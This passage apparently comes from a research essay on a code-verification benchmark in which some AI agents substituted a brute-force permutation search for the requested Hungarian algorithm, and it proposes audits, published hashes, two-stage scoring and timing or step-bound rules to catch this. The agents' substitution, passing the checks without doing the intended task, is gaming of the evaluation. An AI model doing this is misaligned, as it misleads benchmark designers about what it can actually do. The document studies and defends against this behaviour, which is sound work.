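Auditing the source code is a more direct way to detect substitution. Ye and colleagues seem to have concentrated on cases in which the agent did worse with the reference code, which is sensible for finding examples but not for estimating how common substitution is. To estimate that, auditors should read a random sample of programs and publish how many they read, what they counted as a different algorithm, and how many of the programs used one.

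Publishing the programs would let other people repeat the audit, but it would also let future models learn from the solutions. Sosso and colleagues faced this problem with their CLEVER solutions, so they published a SHA-256 hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, and offer the files to researchers on request. Anyone who receives a file can recompute the hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. A benchmark could also publish a hash of each submission, along with only the name and growth rate of its algorithm.

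A benchmark can also split refinement into two stages. The agent first verifies any program g, then provides a fast program f and proves that the two agree. The second stage needs a rule about speed, because otherwise the agent could resubmit g as f and the proof would be trivial. The designers could supply f themselves or use a timing test. If the stages were scored separately, the three agents that listed permutations would get full marks for the first and none for the second. The two stages add work when a fast program is easy to verify directly, as with the formula for adding up fourth powers, so agents should be free to skip the first stage.

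### The permutation search under each rule

The table applies these rules to the munkres program that lists every permutation. The last column covers the program suggested earlier, which runs the Hungarian algorithm, checks the result, and tries every permutation only if the check fails. No agent submitted that program, so its entries are predictions that assume it implements the Hungarian algorithm correctly.

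| Rule | Permutation search | Hungarian algorithm with a check |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every specification, with any code | Passes | Passes |
| Fixed code | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Judge looks for the Hungarian algorithm | Fails, if the judge is right | Depends on the judge's instructions |
| Judge requires loops | Passes if written with loops | Passes if written with loops |
| Specification that cannot be run | Passes | Passes |
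| Ten-second limit with 20 workers | Fails | Passes |
| Proved bound of 100·n³ steps | Fails | Fails without a harder proof |
| Both modes reported | Passes, with scores of 19 and 12 | Passes, with a similar gap |
| Simple program first, fast one second | Passes the first stage only | Passes both stages |

The program with a check can pass a time limit by being fast on the inputs tried, but meeting the proved bound requires a proof that it never falls back on permutations. Someone who wants to assign 200 workers to jobs would probably be happy with the timing test. But if the benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can verify the Hungarian algorithm, this program should not get full marks, because its correctness proof would still hold if the Hungarian part were wrong.
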